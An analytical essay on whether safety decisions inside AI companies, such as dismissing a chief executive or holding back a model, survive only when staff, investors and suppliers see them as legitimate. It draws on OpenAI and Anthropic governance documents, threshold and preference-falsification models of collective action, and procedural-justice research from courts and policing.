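# Why safety interventions inside AI labs may fail without legitimacy among stakeholders

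## Safety interventions, formal authority and legitimacy

Companies that build the most capable AI systems give a few people the power to put safety ahead of commercial plans, such as a board that can dismiss the chief executive or a committee that can stop a release. Such a decision can be lawful and still be reversed within days. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and how he returned five days later under a largely new board.

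One explanation for reversals like this is a lack of legitimacy. The company's stakeholders (its staff, executives, investors, suppliers and major customers) have to live with the decision and carry out much of it, and on this view they cooperate only if they think the process was fair and someone explained the decision to them. The rival explanation is that people undo decisions that hurt them whenever they have the bargaining power to do so, however fair the process was. The two explanations are hard to tell apart afterwards, because people who lose tend to complain about the process as well as the result.

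### Kinds of safety intervention

A safety intervention is a decision inside an AI company that constrains its leaders, staff, products or partners and is made at least partly to reduce risk. The definition says "at least partly" because motives are usually mixed and often disputed. Most interventions fall into four kinds.

| Kind | Typical case | Who can usually order it | Whose cooperation it needs |
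|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a leader | A board dismisses the chief executive | The board of directors | Senior managers, staff, investors |
| Holding or withdrawing a model | The company postpones a release after worrying test results | The chief executive or a delegate; the board or its safety committee can overrule them | Product teams, researchers, waiting customers |
| Imposing a rule on staff | Compulsory monitoring of AI systems that staff use internally | Executives | The researchers and engineers whose work it slows |
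| Limiting a customer | The company blocks an account or refuses a use | Executives, under the contract and usage policy | The customer, and the sales staff and investors who want its money |

OpenAI provided examples of several of these in 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September the company held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. A month earlier, it had introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That overhead is a burden on researchers, for whom computing power is scarce. For customers, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists identity checks, rate limits and permanent bans among its possible safeguards.

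Postponing a release causes a small loss for each of a great many people, while removing a leader causes a large loss for one person, who may have hired many of the staff.

### Who can order what

Formal authority is the power that law, bylaws or contract give a person or body to make decisions. In an ordinary start-up, investors share in this authority. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture investors take board seats in return for their capital, and through the board they can hire and fire senior managers. Directors who dismiss a start-up's chief executive can normally count on the support of at least some of the investors.

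Some AI companies have deliberately separated control from share ownership. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and whose board must serve a stated purpose. Since October 2025 that nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a company can pay profits to shareholders, but its directors must weigh a stated public mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26 per cent of the shares when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

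The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Directors with duties like these are mission guardians, people empowered to put a company's social purpose above its investors' profit. When they hold back a model, they have to disregard the financial interests of people who own about three-quarters of the company, some of whom work there or supply its computing power. The directors' legal authority to do this is clear, but those shareholders may not accept it.

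Most decisions about models never reach a board and instead fall under a frontier safety framework, a published company policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced systems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. They also found that the frameworks often do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Staff at such a company would struggle to say whether an order to stop came from someone with the authority to give it.

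OpenAI and Anthropic are more explicit about who decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. The board may reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

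Even explicit documents can become inconsistent with each other. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and so omits the Safety and Security Committee's later power to stop a deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Until it finishes, an employee who looks up the rules may not learn that the committee has this power, which is the strongest safety check in the company.

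Formal authority also doesn't guarantee control. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control in *Who Can Say No?* as the effective capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome. They warn that formal authority can outlast practical control when AI systems change faster than overseers can follow. A safety committee can also keep its formal authority but lose control if staff stop cooperating, because it depends on them to run the tests, report the results honestly and carry out any hold it orders.

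### Legitimacy as a belief and as a right

The German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) quotes his view that authority rests on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". Weber traced this belief mainly to tradition, faith in a particular leader (charisma), and trust in the legality of the rules. A board that acts under its bylaws relies on legality. A founder who has led the company through its successes may have charisma, and if the board dismisses that founder, staff have to choose between the board's legal authority and the founder's personal authority.

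Weber also held that belief that an order is legitimate makes behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit does. The idea that safety interventions need legitimacy descends from this claim. But Weber was describing political and social orders, and his claim may not apply to companies, whose staff can leave far more easily than citizens can leave a country.

Legitimacy here means that affected people believe that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that the decision should be respected. People can hold one belief without the other. For example, an engineer may accept that the board is entitled to choose the chief executive and still think that a particular dismissal should not stand.

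A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide, whatever anyone believes. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, separates this from perceived legitimacy by asking why people put up with others' power and then whether they should. Philosophers disagree about what confers the right. On Joseph Raz's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A safety committee that has seen alarming test results could meet that standard even if most of the staff, who have not seen them, regard it as a nuisance. Conversely, a chief executive may have everyone's trust but fail the standard by making reckless decisions.

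The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber's definition, arguing that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing in it is not enough. In an AI company, this means checking whether an intervention follows from something staff already accept, such as a charter that puts safety first. If it does, a hostile first reaction may come from missing information, and an explanation could change it. Otherwise, better communication is unlikely to help much.

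Mark Suchman, a sociologist of organisations, divided legitimacy more finely in a 1995 article, *Managing Legitimacy*. One of his types, pragmatic legitimacy, rests on the audience's own interests. Employees who own shares might back a delayed release because they expect a scandal to cost them more than the delay. Pragmatic legitimacy is fragile because it lasts only as long as the audience expects to benefit. It also overlaps with the bargaining-power explanation.

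A decision has moral legitimacy when people judge that the decision, or how it was made, was right. Anthropic appears to seek this kind of legitimacy when it requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. It wants their judgements to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public as well as our employees".

An arrangement has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted, either because it makes sense to them or because they cannot imagine an alternative. Safety testing of new models before release probably has this status at the leading companies by now, but a nonprofit board overruling the investors and staff of a very valuable company does not. Most people who have worked at start-ups have never seen a nonprofit board do this, so they are likely to see the first attempt as a sign that something has gone wrong, even if the bylaws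 permit it.

A safety intervention can also gain legitimacy it doesn't deserve because it looks respectable. Rosenbacke and colleagues use institutional theory to argue that organisations may adopt respectable structures and then carry on as before. Everyone might see a safety committee with distinguished members and no influence as highly legitimate because it has never obstructed their work.

### What makes a procedure seem fair

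Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, rather than of the decision itself. Outcome favourability is how far the decision gives a person what they wanted. Psychologists have measured the two separately since the 1970s, when John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied how people judge legal disputes. Lists of what makes a procedure seem fair vary by author, but six components recur.

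When a committee is considering holding back a model, voice means that the team that built it can state its case to the committee early enough to influence the decision. Neutrality requires that the committee's members have no personal stake in the result and are not acting on grudges. Consistency means applying the same threshold to this model as to the last one. Accuracy requires sound test results and a way to correct mistakes. Respectful treatment means showing the team courtesy and dignity, which includes telling it about the hold before it reads the news in a newspaper. Finally, the committee gives its reasons in enough detail for the team to see how the evidence led to the decision.

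The companies' frameworks already contain some measures that could support legitimacy. Anthropic commits to collecting internal criticism of each risk report and passing it to the decision-makers, and to sharing the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. Its process is weaker on neutrality, because the executives who want to release a model also appoint the group that advises on it.

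These provisions cover decisions about models, but the dismissal of a chief executive falls under the bylaws. Bylaws set out votes and quorums and usually include little about hearing the other side. All six components are also matters of perception. A board may hear everyone and weigh the evidence carefully but be unable to publish its reasons because they are confidential, and staff will judge it on what they can see.

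### Three versions of the claim

The claim that safety interventions fail without legitimacy could mean that no intervention survives unless the people affected believe it is legitimate. A single clear counterexample would refute this, such as a removal that most staff and partners thought unfair but that still stood a year later because a court or a contract kept it in place. But the belief has to be measured independently of the outcome, and preferably before the outcome is known. If observers infer from a decision's survival that people must have accepted it, no evidence could count against the claim. It is also unclear whose belief counts, since a thousand engineers and one supplier of computing power are all stakeholders, and they may disagree.

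A more modest version of the claim is that legitimacy makes an intervention more likely to survive. One counterexample would not refute this, but it would count against the claim if fair interventions collapsed as often as unfair ones with similar stakes and similarly powerful opponents. AI companies have made too few such decisions in public for a proper count, so much of the evidence has to come from research in courts and workplaces, where investigators can compare people who got the same result by different procedures. If a hearing or an explanation made no difference to whether those people complied, even this modest version would be hard to defend.

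Legitimacy may also accompany a safety intervention's survival without causing it. Bargaining power might decide the outcome, after which the winners judge the process fair and even the losers accept it because they have nowhere else to go. On this account, the outcome depends on exit threats, which are credible threats to withdraw labour, money, computing power or business unless the company changes its decision. The evidence against it would be cases where a change in procedure alone, with the result and the available exits held constant, altered what people did. A change in questionnaire answers would not be enough, because an employee can rate a process as fair and still sign a letter threatening to resign.

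When staff don't resist a safety intervention, that does little to show whether they consider it legitimate. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no pushback. Staff may have thought the committee was entitled to decide, but they may equally have thought a delay mattered too little to contest, or had no good way to contest it.

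## How staff and partners can undo a valid decision

Staff and suppliers have no vote on a board's decision, but the board depends on them to carry it out. They can get it reversed in roughly five steps. First, they judge the decision. Second, they learn what their colleagues think of it. Third, they find an alternative, such as jobs at a competitor. Fourth, so many of them threaten to leave together that the company could not replace them quickly. Fifth, the board now has more to lose by keeping the decision than by reversing it, so it reverses it, usually by a lawful vote of its own. The order can vary, and a job offer may come before anyone has thought of leaving. All five steps occurred at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff signed a letter threatening to resign and Microsoft offered them jobs.

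Legitimacy mainly affects how people judge the decision, while bargaining power affects what they can do about it.

### Orders that people accept without question

Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that authority depends on the person who receives an order. If that person accepts the order, it has authority, and otherwise it has none, whatever the organisation chart shows. Barnard gave four conditions for acceptance, all of which must hold at once:

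- The person understands the order.
- The person believes that it is consistent with the organisation's purpose.
- The person believes that it is compatible with his or her own interests as a whole.
- The person is mentally and physically able to comply.

Suppose a safety committee tells engineers to hold back a model "for safety reasons" without giving details. The engineers may not know whether the order covers use inside the company, and they can't tell how it serves the company's purpose. Complying may also cost them money. An explanation could clarify the order's scope and purpose, but it couldn't remove the financial loss. Barnard's theory therefore only partly supports the view that legitimacy decides whether they comply, since self-interest is one of his conditions for accepting an order.

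Barnard thought that each person has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they obey without consciously questioning the authority behind them. The zone is wide when the organisation gives people much more than it asks of them. A researcher who joins an AI company expects to move between projects, so an order to move falls inside the zone. The sudden dismissal of the founder who recruited that researcher probably falls outside it. Barnard added that colleagues help enforce ordinary orders, because they benefit from an organisation that works and disapprove of anyone who disrupts it. When staff believe the board itself is endangering the company, the same social pressure can work against the board.

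*The Concept of Authority* raises an objection to Barnard, which is that superiors have the last word and can dismiss people who refuse. It suggests that consent and coercion can coexist, using the "zone of acceptance" from Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations. Within the zone people comply as a matter of course, and at its edge they weigh whether to comply. Coercion at that edge works well against one engineer but badly against several hundred, because dismissing them would do the damage that they are threatening to do.

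Coercion is also weak where managers can't easily check the work, such as whether staff report test results honestly. Barnard himself focused less on authority and more on responsibility in later life, as *Chester Barnard revisited* (Walsh and Brady, 2019) shows.

### Leaving, protesting and staying loyal

Someone who rejects a decision must choose how to respond. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, says that members of a declining organisation can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Hirschman's "voice" covers everything from private grumbling to mass protest, which is much broader than a chance to state one's case to the decision-maker, so "protest" is a clearer word for it here.

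Leaving and protesting can strengthen or weaken each other. Leaders pay more attention to critics who could leave, but if leaving is very easy, critics may go without protesting. Loyalty makes people put off leaving and try protest first. At an AI company, the most loyal employees may therefore fight a board hardest, while less loyal colleagues quietly take other jobs. Employees who are loyal to the company also may not be loyal to its directors. Their loyalty may be to the chief executive, their own team or the work.

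If thirty engineers resign one at a time over a year because they dislike a decision, the company has to recruit replacements, but the decision stands. If the same thirty announce on one day that they will leave unless the board changes course, they are using exit as a form of protest. Hirschman described something similar in boycotts, where customers leave but promise to return if the policy changes. Threatening to resign requires less sacrifice than a boycott, because nobody has to leave unless the threat fails. Suppliers and large customers can apply similar pressure as far as their contracts allow, for example by delaying an expansion of computing capacity.

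Leaders can also give way before anyone threatens them. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a step that involves losses and that an organisation's leadership can prevent by choosing a different policy. Protest involves losses too, but members who can influence policy get a share of what everyone gains by avoiding the exit. This implies that staff have more power than visible reversals suggest. A board that expects a revolt may weaken a safety intervention or never propose it, and outsiders would then see no reversal.

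### When ownership gives little control

A threat to leave matters only if the people making it would take something valuable with them. In an older economic account of the firm, power comes from owning things. Contracts can't provide for every situation, so when something unforeseen happens, whoever owns the unique machines or buildings can decide who uses them, which gives the owner more bargaining power.

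Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, identified access to critical resources as another source of power. A critical resource might be a machine, an idea or a talented person, and access means being able to use it or work with it. People with access can specialise in the resource, which makes them valuable and therefore powerful. This power depends on making the right investment, whereas an owner has power even without doing any work. An engineer who has spent two years learning how a company trains its models gains power this way, and the board can't simply transfer that knowledge to a replacement.

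Three years later, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales gave the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The shareholders still owned the agency, but those colleagues and clients were used to working with Saatchi and would have been much less productive without him. They conclude that the legal owners of a business built on skill may not hold the power in it.

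They also argued that easier finance had made physical assets less special, since a group of managers could break away, raise money and buy the same equipment. This is only partly true of AI companies. Investors readily fund well-known researchers, but a new company can't train a leading model without a very large number of scarce chips. Departing staff also can't lawfully take the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A board with secure rights to computing power therefore has some protection against a walkout, but it loses much of that protection if its main supplier sides with the staff and offers to hire them.

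Rajan and Zingales argue that Saatchi's directors acted too late, and that well before the dispute they should have taken an interest in who reported to whom and who saw which clients, so that these relationships tied people to the firm. Directors of an AI company could apply this advice by getting to know senior researchers themselves and making sure the chief executive is not the only contact for a vital supplier. Rajan and Zingales also recommend shares that staff receive only if they stay, although shares give staff a financial reason to oppose a costly safety decision.

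### How one signature can become a hundred

Even people with valuable skills take a risk by acting alone. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models choices in which each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have already acted. Its main example is a riot, but it also covers strikes. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure, who have more to lose than tenured teachers, to wait until more people had acted.

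A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. A good job offer or anger at an unfair process can lower the threshold.

A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts first, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still acts, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

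The general rule takes one line. Let r(t) be the proportion of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) the proportion whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the movement stops when F(r) = r. In the second crowd, 1 per cent of people have acted and only 1 per cent have thresholds of 1 per cent or lower, so nobody else joins.

Sudden jumps also occur with more realistic sets of thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. When thresholds lay close to that average, no more than about six people out of 100 acted. When he spread them slightly further, past a standard deviation of about 12.2, nearly all 100 did. As Macy and Evtushenko note in *Threshold Models Revised*, his article shifted attention from the average level of interest in collective action to how that interest is distributed. So if a staff survey shows moderate discontent on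 average, a board can't reliably infer whether staff will revolt.

The table applies the model to 100 employees deciding whether to sign a letter that threatens resignation unless the board reverses a decision. Granovetter did not study this case, and the events and the sizes of their effects are invented for illustration. The "full ladder" company has one employee at each threshold from 0 to 99. The "missing rung" company is the same except that it has nobody at 1 and two people at 2.

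| Event | Assumed effect | Company | Signatures without the event | Signatures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board gives no reasons for its decision | Every threshold above 0 falls by one | Missing rung | 1 | 100 |
| A competitor offers a job to one employee | One of the two thresholds of 2 falls to 1 | Missing rung | 1 | 100 |
| A respected colleague is the first to sign | Everyone counts that signature as two | Missing rung | 1 | 100 |
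| Staff make the letter public, with all the names | Everyone sees every signature, having previously heard of only half (rounded down) | Full ladder | 1 | 100 |
| The board explains its decision well | Every threshold rises by one | Full ladder | 100 | 0 |

The effects are this large because both companies are close to a tipping point. In a less fragile example, 40 of the 100 employees will sign whatever happens, and the other 60 have thresholds spread evenly, one at each number from 20 to 79. Everyone signs. A good explanation that raised each of those 60 thresholds by 20 would slow the letter down, but everyone would still sign. If it raised them by 21, the letter would stall at 40 signatures. If a job offer then lowered the same thresholds by 10, everyone would sign. A good explanation can therefore fail because many people were determined to sign anyway, or because a competitor made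 leaving easy.

The effect of a respected colleague is also less certain than the table suggests. Granovetter considered a person with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100 where 48 have acted. If 15 of the person's 20 friends in the crowd have acted, and friends count double, the person perceives 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. But friends who hold back also count double. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with the missing rung, rarely more than five to ten people acted. In the full-ladder crowd, friendships usually stopped the movement at one person. A famous researcher whom the whole company admires should have more effect than a few scattered ordinary friendships.

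Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Investigators can infer them afterwards from the order in which people signed, but Granovetter acknowledged that such an explanation is circular. A threshold also doesn't distinguish moral objection from self-interest, since two people may have the same threshold for different reasons. The model is of little use if most people would sign, or refuse to, whatever their colleagues did.

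### What a long list of names can hide

Granovetter warned against inferring people's beliefs from what a crowd does. He cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law but could not admit this to one another without losing status. Signatures on a petition can also misrepresent what the signers believe. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) bases a theory of revolution on this gap between private beliefs and public behavior. The theory aims to explain why the fall of the French monarchy in 1789, the Russian in 1917 and the Iranian in 1979 surprised even those closest to events.

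Kuran, an economist, distinguished a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the preference they state in public. He called misstating one's private preference "preference falsification". In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments that others attach to a public position against the discomfort of being untrue to themselves. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is negligible. As one side grows, so do the social rewards for joining it, and people with weaker private sympathy for it join. In one of Kuran's examples, the opposition has no public support and gains none as long as people expect its share to be below 20 per cent. If something pushes their expectations above 20 per cent, its support climbs to 100 per cent, although nobody's private opinion has changed.

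A board can therefore misjudge its staff in two ways. Before it acts, it may mistake their silence for support. In Iran, most politically significant people rushed to join the Shah's new party four years before the revolution, though many resented having to. Once a protest letter is spreading, the board may assume that everyone who signs believes the decision is illegitimate. But some employees will sign because their manager has signed, or because they expect the dismissed chief executive to return and read the list. If 95 per cent of the staff sign, the share who believe the decision is illegitimate could be that high or much lower.

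An anonymous survey taken before the outcome was clear would be better evidence of employees' views than a petition. The order in which people signed also helps a little, because in Kuran's model the people who most strongly favour the losing side are the last to desert it. But his examples come from monarchies with secret police. Employees usually risk much less by speaking honestly, so a petition at a company may be closer to what they really think.

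Discontent does not usually cause cascades of this kind. Kuran stressed that many regimes survive even though most of their subjects dislike them, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tested his theory with computer simulations, treats political cascades as possible but rare. A board can make unpopular decisions for years without provoking a cascade, so it may be unprepared if one happens.

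### When retreat becomes the cheaper choice

Doubting that the signatories would carry out their threat may not help the board much. Retreat looks better when the probability that they would, multiplied by the harm if they did, is greater than the harm from giving way. The harm from giving way includes both the danger that the intervention was meant to reduce and the damage to the board's future authority. If the board thinks a walkout would do ten times as much harm as a retreat, even a one-in-five chance that the threat is real is enough to make it give way.

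Ordinary directors worry that a walkout will destroy the company's value. Directors whose duty is to make AI safer must also consider that the researchers who leave may build the same systems at a competitor with weaker safeguards. The directors would then have lost the company without reducing the danger, so they could reasonably reverse their decision even if they cared nothing for the shareholders' money.

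In these models, legitimacy matters most when staff are hard to replace, can coordinate quickly and have good jobs available elsewhere. If the company can easily hire substitutes, a walkout does little harm, and the board can impose a decision that almost everyone thinks is unfair. If staff can't see what their colleagues are doing, many who would have joined a protest stay quiet. If they have no good alternative, the board can treat their threat to quit as a bluff. The three conditions that make legitimacy matter most tend to hold at the leading AI companies. These companies depend on researchers with rare skills, who can reach each other in minutes on internal chat systems. Several have their headquarters in California, which doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

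The same conditions also strengthen the rival explanation, because they let staff overturn a fair decision that they simply dislike. Fairness and explanation are most likely to change the result when staff have the power to overturn a decision but many are undecided and waiting to see what others do. If nearly everyone would sign at once for money or out of loyalty to a leader, a hearing or an explanation will come too late to matter.

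## Fair hearings and the acceptance of unwelcome rulings

A fair hearing can sway undecided staff only if people who dislike a decision accept it more readily when they think the process was fair. Courts are a good place to check this because almost every case has a loser, who can often appeal, demand a new trial or quietly disobey.

### Control over the case and control over the verdict

In the 1970s, Thibaut and Walker ran mock trials with students. In one experiment, teams competed in a business game, and a trial then decided whether a member of one team had spied on the other. Some trials were adversarial, as in American courts, with a separate lawyer arguing for each side. Others were closer to the inquisitorial procedure of continental Europe, in which one investigator who answers to the court presents the evidence for both sides. The experimenters also varied the verdict. Participants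 thought the adversarial trial was fairer and were more satisfied with it, whether they won or lost. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) recount that these judgements of fairness strongly influenced which procedures disputants preferred and how satisfied they were with how the conflict ended.

Thibaut and Walker explained the result by distinguishing process control, which is control over what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, from decision control, which is the power to determine the outcome. The judge had decision control in both kinds of trial, but the adversarial trial gave the parties more process control. People seemed willing to let someone else decide as long as they could present their own case.

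A safety committee deciding whether to hold back a model keeps decision control. It gives the product team process control if the team chooses its own evidence and speaker, but not if a safety researcher summarises both sides. Anthropic collects internal criticism of its risk reports and passes it to the decision-makers. This arrangement falls between the two, because the critics make their own arguments but someone else delivers them.

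### Why being heard might matter

Thibaut and Walker thought that people valued process control because it improved their chances of a good result. If that were the only reason, people would see no value in a hearing held after the decision was final. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a further reason in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and an authority that listens to them shows that it regards them as full members. People could therefore value a hearing even if it came too late to change the decision.

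Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether people want a say only for the influence it gives them. Students had to draw up class timetables and meet a target set by the experimenter. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some gave it afterwards, knowing the target would not change, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke afterwards thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, so people seem to value being heard even when it cannot change the outcome. Those who spoke beforehand thought it fairer still, partly because they felt more control over the target, so influence seems to matter too.

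Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people judge procedures fair for a mixture of reasons. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* describes two studies, one of Salvadorans and one of US residents, in which trust, neutrality and standing made procedures seem fair partly because they mattered to people's sense of belonging and partly because people linked them to better results. Shapiro and Brett (1993), in *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, studied people who had taken grievances to mediation or arbitration. Concern about results helped explain how fair they thought the procedure was, except among those who had won. How the mediator or arbitrator conducted the procedure was a key influence.

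A board that has to act in secret could therefore gain something by listening to staff afterwards, though less than by listening first. How much is uncertain, because the students in the timetable experiment had lost very little, whereas engineers who have just lost a leader they admire may find a late hearing insulting. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) also point out in *It's Not Over When It's Over* that most researchers have studied what happens before a decision, so less is known about what happens after one.

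Hearings that change nothing also raise a moral problem. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), the legal scholar Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because people care so much about fair procedure that others can easily use it to manipulate them. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that police tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. A safety committee could raise its perceived legitimacy by holding hearings that it ignores, but this would not raise its normative legitimacy.

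Procedure may also matter because people often can't judge the result. *Procedural Justice in Policing* sets out Tyler's view that most people are unfamiliar with legal processes and don't know what a fair outcome would be, so they look for signs that the authorities decided fairly. Sales staff who haven't seen a model's test results are in much the same position. The researchers who built the model are better placed to judge, and if they think the tests were poor, a courteous hearing probably won't change their minds.

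### Chicago residents and federal litigants

Tyler tested these ideas outside the laboratory in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). His interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. Residents who felt more obliged to obey legal authorities reported breaking these laws less often, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Among people who had dealt with the police or the courts, fair treatment influenced their view of those authorities more than a favourable result did.

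In a later review, Tyler and colleagues (2015) concluded that perceived legitimacy affects whether people obey the law and cooperate with the authorities at least as much as the risk of punishment does. But the Chicago residents were reporting their own behaviour, and their sense of right and wrong predicted it better than perceived legitimacy did. Obeying the speed limit is also a much smaller sacrifice than accepting the loss of a leader or a large sum of money.

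*Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993) studied litigants who had more at stake. They were people and companies in federal lawsuits over contracts or injuries, which the court had sent to arbitration. Either side could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial, so accepting it was a choice. In both of the article's studies, litigants who thought the procedure was fair were much more likely to accept the award. Their judgement of the procedure affected acceptance more than the award itself did, whether the researchers measured the award objectively or by the litigants' own opinion of it.

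Companies, like individuals, relied heavily on fairness. This is some reason to think that an AI company's investors and suppliers may also care about how its board treats them. Like the litigants, they have money at stake and a real alternative to accepting the decision.

### Whether fairness causes compliance

None of these surveys randomly assigned some people to a fair process and others to an unfair one. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised this objection in an exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (volume 13, 2017). They accepted that people who report fair treatment by the police tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate tend to obey the law, but they said no one had shown that fairer treatment would make people more law-abiding. Tyler replied that experiments in psychology and management made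 this plausible, but agreed that there was little such research on policing.

Causation could also run the other way, since legitimacy may influence whether people see their treatment as fair, as Trinkner (2019) explains in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*. An employee who already trusts the board may describe a hurried meeting as a proper consultation, while a colleague who distrusts it may call the same meeting a sham. Studies that followed people over time help a little in establishing the direction. When researchers pooled 64 studies, perceived fairness predicted legitimacy and legitimacy predicted compliance, and both links held in the studies that followed people over time. A direct link from fairness to compliance did not hold in those studies.

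In a 2020 update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep added a more basic objection. People's views of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, so one polite encounter is unlikely to change them much. Employees have known their company for a much shorter time, but they still judge a single fair hearing alongside everything else they have seen its leaders do.

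Experiments can settle the direction of causation. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a doctoral thesis that draws on a Scottish field trial and several online experiments, supports a causal role for fair treatment. Many experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary encounters in which the reader has nothing to lose. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) warns that this body of research has important limitations.

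In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep (one of the two critics) and colleagues (2022) tested real policing instead. They randomly chose which of 28 officers would get special training and which half of 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, those officers would patrol. The five-day training taught officers to listen to people, act neutrally, show respect and make clear that their motives were trustworthy. The other officers had half a day of training in how to patrol such streets. Observers who did not know which officers had the special training rode along on 129 shifts, and interviewers surveyed residents before and after the nine-month trial.

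| What the researchers measured | Special training compared with standard training | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Officers giving people a say | 0.39 higher | Yes |
| Disrespectful behaviour by officers | 0.51 lower | Yes |
| Arrests | More than 60% lower | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police harass people | 0.47 lower | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police use too much force | 0.34 lower | Yes |
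| Recorded crime during the trial | 14% lower | Yes |
| Recorded crime after the trial | 10% lower | No |
| Residents' calls about crime during the trial | 9% lower | No |
| Residents' view of how fairly police act | 0.10 higher | No |
| Police legitimacy on the resident's own street | 0.11 lower | No |
| Police legitimacy across the city | 0.11 higher | No |

Figures without a percentage sign are in standard deviations, for which 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a moderate one.

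The trial partly answers the causal criticism, because training changed how officers behaved and recorded crime fell. But it doesn't support Tyler's explanation that fair treatment makes the police more legitimate, which then makes people obey. Weisburd and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it is partly because officers without the training kept answering emergency calls on the same streets. In each city, trained officers supplied only about half to three-fifths of police time. The trial was also too small to detect effects much below 0.2.

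The trial doesn't isolate the effect of procedure either. Residents of the streets with trained officers got more respect, but they also saw far fewer arrests, which is a change in outcome. Either change could explain their lower estimates of harassment.

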